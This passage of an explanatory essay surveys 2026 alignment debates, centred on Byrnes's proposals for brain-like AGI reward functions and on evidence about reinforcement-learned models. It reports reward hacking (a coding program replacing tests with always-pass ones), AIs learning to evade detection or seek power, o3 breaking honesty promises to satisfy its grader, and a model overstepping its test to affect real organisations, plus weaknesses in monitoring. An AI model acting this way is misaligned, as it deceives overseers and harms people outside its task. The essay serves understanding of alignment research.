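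Byrnes explains the difference by where each system gets its abilities. When a language model sees during pretraining that a person wrote a certain word, it becomes more likely to write that word in the same context. This turns observation directly into behavior, so the model picks up human habits too. To illustrate how much pretraining contributes, he uses made-up odds that a model will produce a difficult proof: 1 in 10^50 before training, 1 in 1,000 after pretraining, and 30% after all the reinforcement learning that follows. With these odds, pretraining supplies 47 of the 49.5 orders of magnitude of improvement, or 95%.

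Brains don't automatically copy the behavior they observe. Someone who sees Ahmed standing in line for ice cream learns how to get ice cream, but joins the line only if they want some. Most people also care how Ahmed feels and what he thinks of them, which Byrnes attributes to innate social drives. A brain-like AGI would lack such drives unless programmers built them into its reward function, the part of the program that scores events as good or bad. Without them, it could understand people very well and still not care how they feel or what they think of it.

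Nobody knows how to write a reward function that makes an AGI kind. Existing programs have often found ways to score well without doing what their makers wanted. One that played Tetris paused the game forever so that it couldn't lose, and a coding program can pass a test by replacing it with one that always reports success. Developers could train a second network to recognize and penalize bad behavior, but that network can penalize only what it detects. The AGI might therefore learn to avoid getting caught instead of learning to behave well, and Byrnes expects that it would.

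He also doubts that a weaker, trusted AI could supervise a stronger one. If the stronger AI has spent six months working out a strategy for a new company, the supervisor can't judge its decisions without learning much of what the stronger AI has learned. Because both systems keep changing as they learn, the new ideas could change the supervisor's goals too.

Ryan Greenblatt replied in the comments that developers would probably use language models as components of any such system. This could preserve some of the behavior the models learned from people, though Byrnes doubts that imitation would help.

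The argument that a brain-like AGI would be indifferent to people is stronger than the argument that it would scheme against them. An AI that wanted only a good score on its current task would have little reason to seize power. Byrnes expects a superintelligence to also care about later results, because an AI that wants ambitious projects to succeed is better at completing them. He argues that such an AI would have a reason to seek power, since power helps with almost any long-term goal. His argument is plausible for an AI that runs a company for years, but less so for one that answers separate questions.

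Byrnes is nevertheless more hopeful than Eliezer Yudkowsky, partly because he thinks programmers will be able to choose an AGI's drives. Evolution could influence human behavior only indirectly, by shaping the drives that people then learn from. He also thinks a superintelligence could care about how it acts as well as what it achieves, as a person can sincerely want to be a good friend. Such an AI wouldn't need a perfect idea of the best future, because it might want to leave that decision to people.

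### Building in sympathy and pride

Byrnes hopes to find suitable drives by studying the ones that make people kind. In *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2026), he divides the brain into a part that learns from scratch and an innate part that steers it. The innate part has to react when a thought is about someone else's feelings, but genes can't specify in advance how the learning part will represent that thought. Programmers would face the same problem with an AGI.

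*Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (Byrnes, 2026), from July, considers two rewards for an AGI:

- *Sympathy Reward* makes it pleasant to think that a friend is happy and unpleasant to think that a friend is suffering.
- *Approval Reward* works the same way when the friend is thinking about you. In people, it develops into pride and a wish to live up to the standards of those they admire.

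He would leave out the corresponding drives toward enemies, which make people enjoy an enemy's suffering and pick fights.

Sympathy alone would be dangerous because an AI that only wanted people to feel good might strap everyone to tables and give them heroin. Byrnes hopes that Approval Reward would add honesty and respect for what people want, but he worries that the combination could fail in several ways. The AGI might sympathize with the wrong things, spending resources on the welfare of teddy bears while ignoring people. Its sympathy might also gradually prevail, with the AGI nudging society's norms toward drugged bliss without openly breaking any of them.

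A third worry is that people may behave well partly because they might get caught, but a superintelligence could tell lies that nobody would ever discover, or brainwash people into admiring it. Byrnes answers that some people take pride in being honest even when nobody would mind a lie. He thinks this pride could survive an extreme difference in power, but only in an AGI with the right setup.

Byrnes therefore wants to know where pride in honesty comes from. An AGI rewarded whenever someone praised it would probably learn to seem honest, since seeming honest earns praise. He suggests making it hate confusion and love working things out. He thinks this feeling leads people like him to admire others who share it, and then to take pride in finding and telling the truth. The resulting AGI would be a "truth-seeking disagreeable nerd" that studies the danger from other AIs and explains the options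 to humans instead of acting alone. He writes that he hates this plan and expects it to fail, but that his other ideas seem worse. Even if the AGI gave good advice, people might ignore it.

The plan is far from working code. Nobody has a detailed enough model of human emotions, and programmers would have to find the AGI's own concepts of those emotions and connect them to the reward. Byrnes also has no good answer to whether the AGI should keep adjusting its sense of right and wrong to new feedback. If it does, some of that feedback will eventually be wrong. If it stops, its old lessons may lose their meaning as its understanding of the world changes.

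A commenter proposed making the AGI risk-averse instead, so that it would prefer a small, certain payment to a gamble on taking over the world. Byrnes replied that this could also make it dishonest. If people might reject honest advice about stopping a rogue AI, a risk-averse AGI could prefer to tell them what they wanted to hear and collect its payment, even though the rogue AI would later destroy everyone.

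### Does imitating people make language models safer?

*Success without dignity* suggests that pretraining could give a language model humanlike concepts, including the idea of doing what a supervisor hopes for in the ordinary sense of those words. Developers would then only have to strengthen this idea through training, rather than build it from nothing. The model would also have the concept of fooling its supervisor, though the essay suggests that this might be hard to do when someone checks the model's work.

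*How hard a problem is alignment* says its author has become less worried over the past five years, mainly because of the properties of language models and progress in aligning them. It offers the guess that alignment is 10–20% solved and that the whole job is probably easier than the Apollo program, but predicts that superintelligence will arrive before the work is finished.

Byrnes accepts much of this for models trained mainly to imitate people. He thinks pretraining produces a lot of genuinely nice behavior, some rude or incoherent behavior, and a little niceness that would turn into betrayal given the opportunity. Developers then reward answers that people like, which removes most of the rudeness but can't separate the two kinds of niceness, because they look the same. Reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers rewards whatever succeeds, including cheating that the checker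 misses, so he expects the treacherous kind to grow. Better checkers would slow this, but he doesn't know whether they could stop it.

### What the evidence from 2026 shows

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026), from Apollo Research and OpenAI, tested part of this prediction by examining whether reinforcement learning makes a model follow its grader, the automated process that scores its answers, even against the wishes of users or developers. This is hard to observe because a model that pursues a high score behaves identically to one that pursues what its developers intend whenever the grader rewards the intended behavior.

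The researchers used early and late versions of OpenAI's o3 from a single training run that included no safety training. They trained two copies of each version on thousands of invented memos, articles and other documents, because a model told directly what its grader wanted might have recognized a test. In one copy's documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leaders preferred honesty. In the other's, these preferences were reversed. The copies then did coding tasks in which they had to choose between finishing the job and keeping an explicit promise to be honest.

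| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader seemed to reward finishing | Broke it when the grader seemed to reward honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version's honesty depended far more on what it believed the grader wanted. It had broken the promise about 87% of the time even before reading any documents, so documents that favored finishing the task changed little. Documents that favored honesty nearly eliminated the lying, even though they also described OpenAI's leaders as wanting the task finished. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, the models also increasingly followed the grader's supposed preferences on harmless style choices, such as which quotation marks to use, though the strength of this trend varied.

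Højmark and colleagues first checked the method on models they had trained to please a particular party, such as users, and it correctly identified that party. They also tested an open model that others had trained to cheat on its tests. Its behavior shifted toward the grader's supposed preference by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the ordinary version.

These results support Byrnes's prediction about which way reinforcement learning pushes models. But they come mostly from one training run, without the safety training released models receive, and breaking promises for a better score is still far from plotting against people. Højmark and colleagues expect the problem to grow as companies use more reinforcement learning. They also doubt that broader training will remove it, since a model that correctly guesses what its grader wants gets full marks.

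Released models have also caused problems. *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a test in which Britain's AI Security Institute asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated computer network. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the test and affected real people and organizations. The institute had deliberately left internet access on, and the safeguards that Anthropic uses in its general-release models were off. The rate is therefore weak evidence about ordinary use, but the model didn't reliably stay within the limits of its task.

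Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities and very unlikely to have severe, undetected misalignment that affects all their behavior. Anthropic also expects its safeguards to make catastrophic harm less likely if the models are misaligned. The report acknowledges, among other limitations, that models may recognize tests more often than Anthropic believes and that their abilities or tendencies may change suddenly as they get larger.

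In October, METR researchers Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed these arguments in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, not because alignment training or safeguards had worked. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public also made its monitoring look weaker than the published evidence did. The researchers relied only on the company's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed their review, though it removed nothing.

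If present models are safe mainly because their abilities are limited, the next models may not be safe. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers the danger that AI will speed up its own development, judged the catastrophic risk from July's models to be low but considered it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

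### What should people fund, and what should they slow down?

Someone who sees emulation as the safest route would fund brain scanning and try to delay every other kind of advanced AI until the scans are ready. Byrnes also supports mapping the brain's wiring and would like emulation to come before brain-like AGI. But he doubts that people who had a brain-like AGI could use it to invent brain scanning in time. They would have months, or perhaps a couple of years, before someone else built a dangerous one, and the scanning might require tiny robots that could enter a living brain and record trillions of synapses.

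For brain-like AGI, Byrnes wants researchers to study human social drives and reward functions well before anyone discovers the brain's learning algorithm. Asterisk's *The sweet lesson of neuroscience* also argues that some of the most useful ideas for alignment will come from how the brain's innate steering system teaches the rest of the brain. Byrnes would also like AGI to arrive later, but in *Foom & Doom 1* he worries that campaigns against language models could backfire, because researchers trying to replace language models can say they dislike those models too and present their own, more dangerous work as the safe alternative.

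He doesn't conclude that companies should hurry to build AGI from language models instead. He thinks such systems, if they are possible at all, would either invent brain-like AGI or reach that level through more reinforcement learning and continual learning, which would remove what makes today's models fairly safe.

People who expect present methods to lead to superintelligence have more to work on now. They can fix training tasks that reward cheating, test whether models follow their graders, improve monitoring and study how models represent their goals. *How hard a problem is alignment* calls for the alignment field to grow more than twice as fast as it does now, and also favors having more time before superintelligence arrives.

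Researchers disagree about how much of this work would carry over to a brain-like AGI. Greenblatt thinks training on human feedback, interpretability (studying what happens inside a network) and control methods (limiting the damage an untrusted AI can do) would transfer. Byrnes replies that human feedback only nudges a language model toward some of the habits it already has, whereas a brain-like AGI's reward would have to create its habits from scratch.

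Byrnes has a good case that human feedback methods wouldn't carry over to brain-like AGI, but interpretability probably would. In his own notes, he leans toward using it to find an AGI's concepts of human emotions. Control methods don't depend on where an AI's goals came from, so they should carry over too, though a fast takeoff would leave less time to apply them. Some research would also carry over from brain-like AGI to language models. If reinforcement learning comes to shape language models more than imitation does, their developers will need the theory of reward functions that Byrnes wants.

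### Could the AIs themselves be harmed?

Whether the future goes well also depends on how people treat AIs that can suffer. An emulation would have the clearest claim to moral status, because it would reproduce the processes behind a person's experiences. If the brain is a machine that runs an algorithm, as Byrnes describes it, a brain-like AGI that ran much the same algorithm would have a stronger claim than a language model, which can describe pain because people have written about it. Giving an AGI humanlike drives to make it kind might therefore also make it more capable of suffering.

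Others think it plausible that Claude and ChatGPT already have experiences, even though they work differently from brains. They want more research and, in the meantime, some easy precautions, such as letting a model end a distressing conversation.
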